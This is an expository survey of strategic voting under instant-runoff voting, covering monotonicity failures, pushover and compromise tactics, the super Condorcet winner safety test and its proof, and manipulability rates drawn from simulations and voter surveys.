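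The difference matters most when the candidates stand on a line from left to right. Suppose 100 voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with A at 34, C at 50 and B at 96. A has 42 first preferences, C has 31 and B has 27. B drops out, all of B's ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 58 to 42. All of A's supporters rank C second, so nobody ranks A>B>C and there can be no downward failure in the strict sense. Miller proves that none can occur when everybody's preferences fit a line. But if seven of A's supporters rank B first, A has 35, B has 34 and C has 31. C drops out, and A beats B by 58 to 42.

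Smith (2009), in *(non)Monotonicity and Instant Runoff Voting*, calls this case ballot reversal, since the voters turn their real order upside down. It still depends on non-monotonicity, as described above. Changing A>C>B to A>B>C has no effect under IRV, but then changing A>B>C to B>A>C makes A win, even though it only lowers A.

So when politics is one-dimensional, A's supporters can only try a pushover by ranking the candidate they like least first. The danger depends on how many voters really prefer B to C. On this line C would beat B by 73 to 27, so 12 to 22 switchers would let C win again, and B would need 24 to win. In the first example C led B by only two votes, and B won as soon as A was eliminated.

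### How often the opening arises in models

Published estimates of monotonicity failure range from under 1 per cent of elections to over half. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how voters rank candidates. Most of the estimates also concern upward failures, according to the literature survey in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023), but the pushover tactic requires a downward failure.

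Four simple models give rates for both, always with three candidates and a very large electorate.

| Model | What it assumes | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | Each voter picks one of the six rankings at random | 12.16% | 4.95% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | Every set of totals for the six rankings is equally likely | 4.51% | 1.97% |
| One-dimensional spectrum | Voters spread evenly along a line, candidates dropped on it at random | 6.94% | 0 |
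| Quasi-impartial culture | Every split of first preferences is equally likely, and so is every split of second preferences | 2.11% | 1.05% |

Lepelley, Chantreuil and Berg calculated the exact figures for the impartial anonymous culture, 13/288 and 17/864, in 1996. Smith's *3-Candidate Instant Runoff Voting* (2010) confirmed them by simulation and estimated the rates for the impartial culture and the line. The quasi-impartial figures come from *The Australian Vote*. Its downward rate uses the broader condition, so it covers every pushover opening.

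The impartial culture gives the highest rates because its voters choose rankings at random, so with millions of voters nearly every election is close to a three-way tie on first preferences. In the quasi-impartial model, which was meant to correct this, one candidate has an outright majority in three elections out of four. *The Australian Vote* still considers its rates too high for real elections, where genuine three-cornered contests are less common than the model assumes.

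The figure of zero for the line does not reflect ballot reversals. Smith finds that 2.78 per cent of elections in that model, or one in 36, are open to a reversal that elects the candidate with the most first preferences.

In all four models, openings for a pushover occur in a small share of elections, but they are more common among elections where IRV and plurality voting would choose different winners. The pushover is possible only in those elections, because the sincere winner must have less than a third of first preferences and so cannot be the first-round leader. Smith puts the downward rate among them at 16 per cent under the impartial anonymous culture and 20 per cent under the impartial culture. The voters with a reason to consider this tactic are the supporters of a first-round leader who loses after transfers.

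Before these studies, reformers often quoted a much lower figure. Crispin Allard estimated in 1996 that if Britain used IRV for its general elections, a failure would occur less than once a century. In 2009, Smith argued that Allard had left out a factor of six for the ways of naming the three candidates, got the remaining calculation wrong, and ignored upward failures, and that the estimate was about 1,000 times too low. Smith campaigns for a rival voting method, but Lepelley and colleagues' exact results also rule out anything like Allard's figure for the models they studied. Smith's own first figures for downward failures were also too low, and the 2010 tables replaced them.

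### Why closeness matters

Ornstein and Norman (2013), in *Frequency of monotonicity failure under Instant Runoff Voting*, tried to make the candidates more realistic. They placed 1,001 voters on a two-dimensional map of political issues and had each voter rank three candidates by distance. The candidates started at random positions, then used polls to move in small steps to where they would gain first preferences. The researchers simulated 5,000 elections for each setting, with four different arrangements of voters.

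Upward failures were possible in 0.7 to 51 per cent of all elections, depending on the arrangement. Among competitive elections, where the last-placed candidate has more than a quarter of first preferences, the range was 15 to 51 per cent. The highest rates came from an electorate split into two unequal camps. Two candidates settled in the larger camp with about 30 per cent of the vote each, leaving the third with about 40 per cent, so nearly every election was competitive.

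Ornstein and Norman did not count downward failures, and in nearly all the failures they found, a Condorcet winner was eliminated early. Miller's second upward condition requires most voters to prefer the eliminated candidate to the winner, and those voters could elect that candidate by ranking him or her first. Every upward failure is therefore also an opening for a compromise vote. Ornstein and Norman's 51 per cent reflects the risk of centre squeeze and has little bearing on how often a pushover vote would work.

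Miller counted both kinds in three sets of 256,000 randomly generated elections, each with about 30 million voters. The candidates averaged a third of the first preferences each, and the sets differed in how much the shares varied around that average. The overall rates also differed between the sets, but the differences nearly disappeared when he compared elections in which the last-placed candidate had the same share of first preferences.

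Upward failures become possible when the last candidate's share passes 25 per cent. Their rate starts at about 10 to 15 per cent of elections and rises to about 45 per cent in the closest. Downward failures begin when that share is around 20 per cent and reach a rate of about 15 per cent in the closest elections. More than half of the closest elections were open to one or the other.

Miller then studied 2,642 contests in English constituencies at the five general elections from 1992 to 2010. Britain votes by plurality, so he treated the real votes as first preferences and used surveys to fill in second preferences. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the contests were open to any failure, and about 0.3 per cent to a downward one. One candidate had a majority in 60 per cent of the contests, and about 95 per cent were not competitive. Among the competitive contests, failures were about as common as in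 the simulations, and among the closest, the share open to failure approached or passed half.

Miller concludes that nobody should dismiss monotonicity failure as a curiosity. He adds that supporters of IRV expect it to free people to vote for third candidates and so bring more three-way contests, which are where failures occur. That makes the 1 to 2 per cent a poor guide to what England would see after a change of system. But even among Miller's closest random elections, about six out of seven have no opening for a pushover in the strict sense.

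### Testing how usable the opening is

Eivind Stensholt of the Norwegian School of Economics has argued for some years that opportunities for pushover voting exist but are of little use. *What Happened in Burlington?* (Stensholt, 2015) set out the conditions that may allow the tactic. A later working paper, *What is wrong with IRV?*, concluded that monotonicity failures are not rare but are hard to predict and risky to exploit, and that this explains why there is so little evidence that they affect results. *Anomalies of Instant Runoff Voting* (Stensholt, 2020) called these failures a "minor nuisance" and treated the elimination of a clear Condorcet winner as more serious.

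The 100-voter example is a good test of this because it is a favourable case. The leader has ten votes to spare, and the window is six voters wide. Suppose A's campaign has a poll that matches the table at the start of this section and decides to move seven of the A>C>B voters, a number near the middle of the window.

If the poll is exactly right, A wins by 53 to 47. Now suppose that two of the voters it recorded as A>C>B actually rank C>A>B. The sincere scores are then A 39, C 33 and B 28, and the plan needs more than 5 switchers but fewer than 6, which is impossible. If the seven switch anyway, A falls to 32, C has 33 and B has 35, so A drops out and B beats C by 56 to 44. An error of two voters in 100 is enough to elect the switchers' last choice, and ordinary polls are often wrong by more than that.

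The campaign needs to know the second preferences of C's supporters as well as everyone's first preferences. The first-preference scores could still be 41 for A, 31 for C and 28 for B, but with 19 of C's supporters ranking B second and 12 ranking A second, the reverse of the original figures. C still wins if everyone votes sincerely. But if four of A's supporters switch to B, C is eliminated and B beats A by 51 to 49. Any larger switch also elects B. A poll of first choices would give the same result in both cases, so the campaign could not tell from it that the switch would elect B.

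The plan also depends on the second choices of B's supporters. If 18 of them rank C second instead of 22, and the other ten rank A second, A beats C by 51 to 49 without any tactical voting. A's supporters then gain nothing by switching, and if 11 of them switch, B wins.

Even with a perfect poll, the tactic works only if at least four and at most nine of the 20 A>C>B voters switch. A public appeal cannot easily recruit only a third of its audience. If all 20 switched, B would win by 69 to 31, and if only two did, the result would not change.

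This evidence supports Stensholt's second and third claims well, but the first needs to be narrower. Monotonicity failures overall are not rare in close three-way contests, though only a minority are the downward failures that a pushover requires. In Miller's English data, downward failures occurred in about three in 1,000 contests.

An official counting votes would not notice a failure, because finding one requires comparing the ballots people cast with others they might have cast. The report by Northern Ireland's former Chief Electoral Officer, Pat Bradley, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Miller quotes him as saying in 1995 that 22 years of elections there had shown no sign of the problem in practice. Researchers have since found failures by going through full sets of real ballots, but this shows where voters could have exploited one, not that anybody did.

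### The dispute between FairVote and its critics

FairVote's page gives several reasons for thinking monotonicity matters little. In its example, Andrea has 39 first preferences, Belinda 35 and Cynthia 26. Cynthia is eliminated and Andrea wins by 65 to 35. If ten of Belinda's supporters rank Andrea first instead, Belinda is eliminated and Cynthia beats Andrea by 51 to 49.

FairVote argues that Andrea lost because ten voters left Belinda, not because they joined Andrea, and that the result would have been the same if those ten had stayed at home. The arithmetic is correct, and it also applies to the pushover tactic, where A wins because B gains votes, not because A loses them. But the problem remains, because A's supporters can only give B votes by taking them from A.

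FairVote calls the pushover tactic "a tremendously risky venture". If too many people use it, their favourite may be eliminated before the last round or lose in it. The group also says that the tactic is counter-intuitive and that voters would need reliable information about one another's first and later choices, which they are unlikely to have. The example supports the points about risk and information.

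FairVote's page claimed there was no evidence of monotonicity ever playing a role in an IRV election. In an annotated copy on the Range Voting website, critics cited Burlington's 2009 election, where the winner would have lost with about 750 more first preferences from a rival's supporters. FairVote replied in *Response to Faulty Analysis of Burlington IRV Election* that non-monotonicity could have affected that election but did not, and that nobody would have thought switching votes this way a sensible strategy.

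The critics mainly object that FairVote answers the wrong complaint. They care less about tactical voters than about a sincere voter who ranks a hated candidate last and then learns that the candidate would have lost if ranked first. It is no comfort to that voter that few people would rank a hated candidate first on purpose. Miller describes a similar problem for campaigns. A candidate who is on course to win can persuade some of a rival's supporters in the last few days and lose because of the added support.

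FairVote's argument is about tactics and its critics' is about fairness, so both can be right. On whether voters should try a pushover strategy, FairVote's argument is stronger, and its critics hardly dispute it.

The political scientist Jack Nagel took a position between them in *Comments on Ornstein and Norman* (2013). He cautioned supporters of IRV about claiming that monotonicity failures will always be rare, but he expected their strategic use to be rare because it is so difficult. He added that voters who exploit an upward failure help to elect the Condorcet winner, which he regards as harmless or better, while voters who exploit a downward failure may stop the Condorcet winner from being elected.

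The second of these happens in the 100-voter example, where C would beat both others head to head and a well-judged pushover replaces C with A. Nagel finds it somewhat reassuring that, even then, IRV cannot elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose to each of the others. But that guarantee applies only to the rankings on the ballots, which may not be voters' real preferences. When 11 of the A>C>B voters switch, B wins, although 60 of the 100 voters really prefer A to B and 51 really prefer C to B.

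## When no coalition can change the winner

A coalition can replace the sincere winner only by making that candidate come last in some round of the count. In the compromise example, A lost the last round to C, and in the pushover example, C came last of three. Some winners have so much support that no coalition can make them come last in any round. Durand gave a test that identifies these winners from the voters' sincere rankings alone, without a search through the possible tactics.

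### Above average against every group of rivals

Choose any group of candidates and suppose that only they are standing, so that each ballot counts for whichever of them it ranks highest. With *n* voters and *k* candidates in the group, the average score is *n*/*k*. A super Condorcet winner is a candidate who scores above this average in every group of two or more candidates that includes him or her. For a candidate W, the condition is

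W's first-preference score in S > *n* / |S|

for every group S that contains W and at least one rival, where |S| is the number of candidates in S.

A super Condorcet winner W needs more than half the votes against any one rival, so W is also a Condorcet winner. W also needs more than a third of the votes against any two rivals, more than a quarter against any three, and so on. The number of groups containing W to check is 3 with three candidates, 7 with four, and 511 with ten.

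A Condorcet winner with more than a third of first preferences in the full field always passes, because a candidate's score cannot fall when rivals leave, and a third is enough in any group of three or more. This is often quicker to check. The *Dominant mutual third set* page on Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods, traces the study of such candidates to a 2004 mailing-list post by Green-Armytage. In a large field, a super Condorcet winner can have far less than a third of first preferences, for example just over a tenth among ten candidates.

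A centrist can pass the test if the other candidates are far enough apart. In the compromise example, A was at 28 on the line and B at 78, and C had only 25 first preferences. If A is at 10 and B at 90 instead, C has 40 first preferences, A has 31 and B has 29. C beats A by 69 to 31 and B by 71 to 29, so C is a super Condorcet winner. To make C come last, a coalition would have to raise A and B to at least 40 votes each, but only 60 ballots are available for the two.

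### The proof

Suppose that W is a super Condorcet winner, and that a coalition changes its ballots and elects another candidate, X.

1. Everyone who changed their ballot prefers X to W, by the definition of a coalition. Everyone who prefers W to X has therefore voted sincerely.
2. Since X won, W dropped out in some round. Let S be the group of candidates still in the count at the start of that round. X belongs to S, because X never dropped out.
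3. Consider the voters who sincerely rank W above everyone else in S. They prefer W to X, so their ballots are unchanged and count for W in this round. W's score is therefore at least as high as it would be in S on sincere ballots.
4. That sincere score is more than *n*/|S|, because W is a super Condorcet winner.
5. The scores in the round add up to at most *n*, so the lowest of them cannot be more than *n*/|S|. W's score is higher than that, so W is not last and does not drop out, which contradicts step 2.

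So no coalition can elect X. By the same reasoning, with no ballots changed, W wins the sincere count. Ties do not matter because W is strictly above the average in every round. Leaving places blank does not help the coalition either, because it only lowers the average.

The test has to cover every group of candidates because a coalition can change the order in which W's rivals drop out. W may then face a group of rivals that would not have occurred in the sincere count.

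Step 3 requires X to still be in the race, so the proof uses only groups that contain both W and X. Coalitions may therefore be able to elect one rival of the winner but not another. In the original compromise example, A beats B by 53 to 47 and has 40 of the 100 first preferences. No coalition can elect B, but six voters can elect C.

Electowiki's *Resistant set* page describes an earlier idea based on the same relation between two candidates. Kristofer Munsterhjelm proposed in 2023 that one candidate "disqualifies" another by scoring above average in every group that contains them both. A super Condorcet winner is a candidate who disqualifies all the others. The page is still labeled as research in progress. Munsterhjelm was mainly looking for rules that resist burying, while Durand's proof covers every possible change of ballots under IRV.

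### The test with three candidates

For no coalition to be able to change the result of a three-candidate election, the winner must beat each rival one to one and have more than a third of first preferences. In each of the two worked examples, the winner fails one of these conditions.

| | Compromise example | Pushover example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere winner | A | C |
| Pairwise contests | beats B 53 to 47, loses to C 40 to 60 | beats A 53 to 47, beats B 51 to 49 |
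| First preferences (more than 33⅓ needed) | 40 | 31 |

A coalition can defeat A because a majority of voters prefer C to A, and they can elect C by all ranking C first. The same is true of any winner who would lose a head-to-head contest, however many candidates are running.

Durand's doctoral thesis, *Towards less manipulable voting systems* (2015), extends this point to every voting rule under which a majority that knows the other ballots can decide the result. These include most familiar rules, such as plurality and the Borda count. When there is no Condorcet winner and no pairwise contest is tied, every candidate loses head-to-head to at least one other, so no result under these rules is safe from coalitions.

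C, the winner in the pushover example, wins both pairwise contests but has only 31 first preferences. The other 69 ballots are enough to give A and B more than 31 votes each, which would eliminate C. If C had 34 first preferences and still won both contests, the remaining 66 ballots would be too few to give both rivals even 34.

A score below a third can also make a narrow kind of compromise vote possible. In the 2008 election in Pierce County, McCarthy would have beaten both Bunney and Goings head to head but had only 32 per cent of the votes when those three remained. As with a pushover, the number of Bunney's supporters switching to Goings had to be larger than McCarthy's lead over Goings and smaller than Bunney's lead over McCarthy.

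### Why it matters that one candidate drops out at a time

The proof depends on a rule that removes only the candidate in last place. Durand extends the result to the exhaustive ballot, in which voters vote again in each round. Coalition members can change their votes between rounds, but the voters who prefer W keep voting for W, so W's score stays above the average.

A two-round election gives less protection when there are four or more candidates, because everyone outside the top two drops out at once. A candidate can have more than the average number of first preferences and still come third. Suppose 50 voters hold each of the 24 possible rankings of W, X, Y and Z, and 20 more rank them W, X, Y, Z. W has 320 of the 1,220 first preferences when all four stand, 420 against any two rivals and 620 against any one, so W is a super Condorcet winner.

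Suppose the 600 voters who prefer X to W act together, with 420 ranking X first and 180 ranking Y first and X second. X has 420 votes, Y has 330, W has 320 and Z has 150. If only the top two advance, X faces Y and wins by 640 to 580. Under IRV, only Z drops out in the first round, leaving W with 420 votes, X with 420 and Y with 380. Y drops out next, and W beats X by 620 to 600.

Critics of IRV often favour rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Durand's thesis shows that a Condorcet winner is safe from coalitions under all such rules if and only if, for every pair of rivals, more than half the voters rank the candidate above both. With three candidates, that requires an outright majority of first preferences, whereas IRV protects a Condorcet winner who has just over a third. Some of these rules give more protection than this condition guarantees, and Durand shows that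 several hybrids of IRV and pairwise contests also protect every super Condorcet winner.

The simplest hybrid elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise counts the ballots by IRV. Durand's thesis proves that a change of this kind never makes an election newly open to manipulation. Suppose IRV elects W and no coalition can change the result. Then W loses no pairwise contest, because a majority that preferred another candidate could have elected that candidate by ranking them first. A coalition for X cannot make X beat W head to head, because its members already prefer X and everyone else votes sincerely. X therefore cannot become the Condorcet winner and would have to win the ordinary IRV count, where the coalition fails. The hybrid would also elect the squeezed centrist in the compromise example without any tactical voting.

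### An election that fails the test but is still safe

Passing the test guarantees that no coalition can change the winner, but an election can fail it and still be safe from every coalition. Durand's thesis contains a 17-voter example, originally used to compare two-round elections with their instant version, which is the same as IRV when there are three candidates.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
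|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Y |
| 4 | W | Y | X |
| 8 | X | W | Y |
| 4 | Y | W | X |

Y drops out first with four votes, which pass to W, and W beats X by 9 to 8. W would also beat Y head to head by 13 to 4. But W is not a super Condorcet winner, because its five first preferences are less than a third of the 17 votes.

Only four voters prefer Y to W. They already rank Y first, so they can do nothing more to stop Y dropping out. Eight voters prefer X to W. X cannot beat W in the last round, so they need W to drop out first, and at least one of them must rank Y first to bring Y level with W. But eight of the other nine voters prefer Y to X, so with that extra support Y would get at least nine of the 17 votes in the last round and beat X. Y is the last choice of all eight of X's supporters, so this would be a worse result for them than W winning.

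X's supporters could have won if each round had been a separate vote. If two of them had voted for Y in the first round, X and Y would have had six votes each and W five. All eight could then have voted for X in the second round, and X would have beaten Y by 9 to 8.

If the winner would lose a head-to-head contest, a coalition can always change the result. An election that fails the test but is still safe from manipulation must therefore fail it in a group of three or more candidates. In the two collections of real preferences that Durand examined, nearly all the elections that resisted manipulation had a super Condorcet winner.

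### Random rankings and the converse

De Panafieu and colleagues studied the impartial culture, a model in which voters choose their rankings at random. They proved that, as the number of voters grows, the probability that an election has no super Condorcet winner and yet no coalition can change the winner falls to zero. A large random election with no super Condorcet winner is therefore almost certain to be open to manipulation under IRV.

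The result depends on how close such elections are. With four candidates and a million voters, each of the 24 rankings has about 41,667 supporters, and a candidate's first-preference total typically differs from 250,000 by a few hundred. A few hundred voters can therefore change the order in which candidates are eliminated, and a coalition can recruit them from the tens of thousands who support each ranking.

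The proof builds a coalition for any election of this kind. All its members sincerely rank the winner, W, last, so the coalition succeeds whichever rival replaces W. Because W fails the test, W's score is no higher than the average in some group of candidates. The coalition has to get every candidate outside that group eliminated, then make W come last within it.

Suppose W is below average in the group W, X and Y, which excludes Z. On sincere ballots, X drops out first, so the count never reaches this group. Two sets of voters, all with the sincere ranking Z, X, Y, W, can change this.

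- **The removers** get Z out of the count. In this example 400 of them submit X, Y, Z, W, which takes 400 votes from Z in the first round. They put X above Y and Y above W, as before, so once Z has gone their ballots count exactly as their sincere ones would.
- **The balancers** even out the scores of X and Y. In this example 300 of them submit Z, Y, X, W. Their ballots still count for Z in the first round, so they do not interfere with the removers. When Z drops out, their votes go to Y instead of X.

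| Ballots and round | W | X | Y | Z | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, first round | 250,100 | 249,800 | 249,900 | 250,200 | X |
| Sincere, second round | 333,600 | – | 332,900 | 333,500 | Y |
| Sincere, last round | 500,300 | – | – | 499,700 | Z |
| Tactical, first round | 250,100 | 250,200 | 249,900 | 249,800 | Z |
| Tactical, second round | 333,200 | 333,400 | 333,400 | – | W |

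Without the balancers, Y would have had 333,100 votes in the second tactical round, 100 fewer than W, and would have dropped out. X had 333,700, more than it needed. The coalition has 700 members, fewer than one voter in a thousand.

The construction is the same with more candidates. The removers rank every candidate outside the chosen group below the rivals inside it, and these outsiders are eliminated one after another. The balancers then divide the votes inside the group so that every rival is ahead of W.

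The construction can fail if there are too few recruits or the gap is too large to close. Either can happen when the number of voters with some ranking is unusually far from its expected value. De Panafieu and colleagues show that the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows, for a suitable definition of "unusually far".

The other problem is that W may fail the test so narrowly that the rivals cannot all overtake W. With 100 voters and three candidates, if W has 32 votes, the two rivals can have 34 each. If W has 33, the rivals share 67, so one of them can at best tie with W. For any group, at most one whole-number score causes this problem. The probability that W has exactly that score is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. For a group of three in an electorate of a million, it is below one in a thousand.

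The proof uses very wide safety margins. With four candidates and a million voters, it would require at least 48,000 removers, although 400 were enough in the example. Only about 41,667 voters hold the ranking from which the removers are drawn, so the proof does not work for an electorate of that size. As written, it covers only electorates of more than about 1.4 million with four candidates, and more than 800 million with five. De Panafieu and colleagues also simulated random elections, and the results agree closely with the limits they calculated.

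The construction relies heavily on every ranking having plenty of supporters, as it does in the impartial culture, which De Panafieu and colleagues call unrealistic. Real electorates can have rankings that hardly anyone holds. In the 17-voter election, nobody ranks W last, so the coalition would have no members.

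## How often an election is open to manipulation

The manipulability rate of a voting rule is the share of elections, simulated or real, in which some group of voters could get a result they all prefer by voting tactically. For IRV the rate is about 4 per cent in two collections of rankings by real people, and 88 per cent in a model where voters rank ten candidates at random. The rates differ mainly because real voters tend to agree, at least a little, about which candidates are stronger.

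### What the rate counts

To compute the rate, researchers check whether each losing candidate, or challenger, could have won if the voters who prefer the challenger to the sincere winner had voted tactically. For IRV, Green-Armytage wrote a program that tries every order of elimination in which the challenger wins. With four candidates, there are six such orders for each of the three challengers. In each round, the program checks whether the challenger's supporters have enough ballots to force out the next candidate in that order. Any ballots they give to another candidate stay with that candidate until he or she is eliminated.

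The test assumes that the coalition knows every other ballot and that its members vote exactly as planned. No real group is in that position, so de Panafieu and colleagues treat the rate as a measure of regret, not a forecast. The rate also counts every election open to manipulation equally, so the compromise example, where extra switchers do no harm, counts the same as the pushover example, where extra switchers can elect their own last choice.

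In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) list several ways to refine the measure, such as weighting each opportunity for manipulation by the size of the coalition it needs, its margin for error, the risk of a backfire, or how easily other voters could block it. They kept the plain count because it needs no further assumptions, and they treat the frequency of actual manipulation as a separate and harder question. They think it reasonable to expect that, other things being equal, a rule with more opportunities for manipulation will be manipulated more often.

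### When voters rank at random

In the impartial culture model, where voters pick their rankings at random, the proportion of elections open to manipulation under each voting rule approaches a limit as the number of voters grows. De Panafieu and colleagues calculated the limits for IRV with up to 14 candidates.

| Candidates | IRV | Two rounds, top two advance | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 100% |
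| 4 | 34.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 62.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |

The limiting rates for large electorates are a good guide even for small ones. In Green-Armytage's simulations with three candidates, 13.6 per cent of IRV elections were open to manipulation with nine voters, 16.0 per cent with 99 and 16.6 per cent with 999.

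Plurality reaches 100 per cent because a random electorate is nearly tied. Suppose that 100 voters hold each of the six rankings of W, X and Y, and one more voter ranks them W, X, Y. Under plurality, W wins with 201 votes to 200 for each rival. But 300 voters prefer X to W, and X wins easily if they all vote for X. Under IRV, the same 300 voters cannot make X win. To push W into last place, they would need X and Y to have at least 201 votes each, but the two have only 400 ballots between them. W therefore reaches the last round and, if it faces X there, wins by 301 to 300. Green-Armytage uses electorates of this kind, with one voter more than perfect balance, to explain why IRV resists a coalition when most other rules do not.

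IRV's own limit with three candidates follows from a short calculation. W is safe if W beats X, beats Y and has more than a third of first preferences. In a large random electorate, W's margin on each of these three tests follows a bell curve centred on zero, so W passes each test half the time. The margins are correlated, because a voter who ranks W first helps W on all three. The correlation is 1/3 between the two pairwise contests and 1/√2 between either contest and the first-preference score. The standard formula for three such margins all being positive is

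1/8 + (arcsin ρ₁ + arcsin ρ₂ + arcsin ρ₃) / 4π,

where the ρs are the three correlations. It gives 0.277. Any of the three candidates could be the safe one, so the chance that the election is safe is 3 × 0.277, or 0.831, and the chance that it is open is 0.169. In just over half of the open elections there is no Condorcet winner. In the rest there is one, but with less than a third of first preferences.

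W must pass more tests with each additional rival, and with 14 candidates there are 8,191. The share of IRV elections open to manipulation therefore tends to 100 per cent as the number of candidates grows.

With three candidates, the two-round system is as hard to manipulate as IRV because the two rules are then the same. With four or more, supporters of X can eliminate W by getting X and a weaker candidate, Y, into the top two. In a balanced electorate, half the voters prefer X to W. Suppose a share α of them vote for X and the rest for Y. X must beat Y in the last round, where X gets α/2 of all votes from this group and 1/6 from the other voters. So 1/6 + α/2 must be more than 1/2, which means α must be more than 2/3. Y must also finish ahead of W in the first round, which with *m* candidates requires α to be less than (*m* − 1)/*m*. With three candidates, both limits are 2/3, so no value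 of α works. With four, any value between 2/3 and 3/4 works.

De Panafieu and colleagues use the impartial culture model partly because researchers widely regard it as a worst case. Elections in the model are nearly tied, so a tiny fraction of voters can change the course of the count. Green-Armytage and colleagues consider the model unrealistic because it predicts plurality elections in which all candidates get nearly equal shares. The rate of 35 per cent for four candidates therefore applies to an electorate with no overall preference among them.

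### What happens when some voters agree

In the perturbed culture model, each voter holds a shared ranking with probability θ (theta) and otherwise picks a ranking at random. The model is identical to the impartial culture when θ = 0, and all voters agree when θ = 1. Oliver Williamson and Thomas Sargent introduced it in 1967 to study how often a Condorcet winner exists.

Durand proved that each of the three rules has a threshold in this model. In a large electorate, manipulation is almost always possible when θ is below the threshold and almost never possible when it is above. With *m* candidates, and at least three of them, the thresholds are:

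- plurality: (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2);
- two rounds: (*m* − 3)/(5*m* − 3);
- IRV: 0.

With four candidates, plurality's threshold is 2/10, or 20 per cent. Suppose the common ranking is W, X, Y, Z. At the threshold, 20 per cent of voters hold this ranking and the other 80 per cent rank the candidates at random. W gets the first 20 per cent plus a quarter of the other 80 per cent, which makes 40 per cent. Half of the random voters prefer X to W, which is also 40 per cent of all voters. If fewer voters share the common ranking, those who prefer X to W outnumber W's voters and can elect X by all voting for X.

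The two-round threshold is 1/17, or about 6 per cent. At this threshold, W has 5/17 of the votes, and 8/17 of voters prefer X to W. Those voters have to raise both X and Y to W's level. X needs 5/17, and Y needs 3/17 more because it already has 2/17 from voters who prefer W to X. Together these require exactly the 8/17 available.

The next table applies the same reasoning to 2,400 voters, with the random voters spread evenly over the 24 rankings. A coalition succeeds when enough voters prefer X to W.

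| θ | W's first preferences | Voters who prefer X to W | Needed under plurality | Needed under two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 690 | 1,140 | 691 | 1,097 |
| 10% | 780 | 1,080 | 781 | 1,292 |
| 25% | 1,050 | 900 | 1,051 | 1,877 |

At 5 per cent both rules are open to manipulation, at 10 per cent only plurality is, and at 25 per cent neither is.

IRV is safe in all three rows. When *k* candidates remain, W's expected share is θ + (1 − θ)/*k*, which is above the average of 1/*k* for any positive θ. W is therefore a super Condorcet winner, whom no coalition can dislodge, once the electorate is large enough for this advantage to outweigh random variation. With θ at 1 per cent and 100,000 voters, W leads each rival head to head by an expected 1,000 votes, and chance typically moves that lead by about 316. With a million voters, the expected lead is 10,000 and the typical variation about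 1,000. Durand shows that, for all three rules, the rate approaches 0 or 100 per cent exponentially fast as the electorate grows.

This also explains the rates of 17, 35 and 50 per cent in the first table. They apply only at IRV's threshold, which is exactly where the impartial culture lies. If just one voter in a hundred holds a common opinion, the rates fall to nearly zero in a large electorate.

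The model unrealistically treats voters' preferences as one shared ranking plus noise. Durand compares it to physicists' simplified models of magnets, which correctly predict an abrupt change despite getting the details wrong. Whether the model is also right about elections depends on the results with more realistic voters.

### Simulated electorates and survey answers

Green-Armytage's simulations also used a spatial model and a survey. In the spatial model, voters and candidates take random positions on one or more political issues, and each voter prefers candidates whose positions are closer to their own. The survey, the American National Election Studies, asked people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. He converted the ratings in 21,474 responses from 1968 to 2008 into rankings, then simulated an election for every set of three to six politicians rated in the same presidential year. This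 produced 931 elections with three candidates.

The table gives the rates for the survey elections and includes minimax for comparison. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is the smallest, so it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

| Candidates | IRV | Two rounds | Minimax | Plurality | Borda count | Approval voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 28.0% | 28.9% | 55.3% | 57.8% |
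| 4 | 7.9% | 9.7% | 41.3% | 50.5% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 18.2% | 50.6% | 62.3% | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 27.6% | 56.8% | 69.6% | 92.1% | 88.2% |

In the spatial model with four issues and 99 voters, IRV is open to manipulation at similar rates, from 3.1 per cent with three candidates to 18.5 per cent with six. Green-Armytage tested a simple tactic in which everyone who prefers the challenger to the winner ranks the challenger first and the winner last. It worked against IRV in 21 per cent of elections with ten candidates, 50 per cent with 20 and 72 per cent with 30. Having many candidates can remove much of IRV's advantage in resisting manipulation, though rules such as plurality and Borda were open to the same tactic in almost every election with ten candidates or more.

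Most elections that can be manipulated under IRV can be manipulated by compromise. Among the three-candidate survey elections, 2.0 per cent could be manipulated if everyone who preferred the challenger to the winner ranked the challenger first, compared with 3.1 per cent that could be manipulated by any strategy. With six candidates, the figures were 13.8 and 22.1 per cent. Green-Armytage suggests that many of the other manipulable elections require a pushover strategy, which is much harder to carry out. Under plurality, every manipulable election can be manipulated by compromise, so manipulation is easier as well as more often possible. Comparing only the raw rates therefore understates IRV's advantage over plurality.

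Manipulating an election with more candidates does not necessarily require a more complicated strategy. In *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote*, Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues (2025) compared manipulation with three and four candidates left under the single transferable vote, which is the same as IRV when there is one seat to fill. They found that most of the manipulation took place with three candidates left, and that the system was less manipulable than the others they studied.

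Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman then compared 54 rules in three-candidate elections. Their largest source was the Politbarometer, a regular German survey in which people rate politicians, and they built 126,637 elections from 610 of its surveys between 1977 and 2008. IRV was open to manipulation in 2.0 per cent of them, compared with 15.4 per cent for minimax, 22.5 per cent for plurality, 28.1 per cent for approval voting and 37.7 per cent for the Borda count. The American survey gave almost the same ordering of the rules, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99.

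They also measured how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating if everybody voted sincerely. IRV did so in 94.5 per cent of the German elections, compared with about 95 per cent for both minimax and Borda and 90 per cent for plurality. Choosing a ballot at random and electing its first choice is never open to manipulation, but it elected the highest-rated candidate only 52 per cent of the time. The hybrid that elects a Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses IRV was better than IRV on these two measures, with exactly the same manipulability rate and a slightly higher score of 95.2 per cent.

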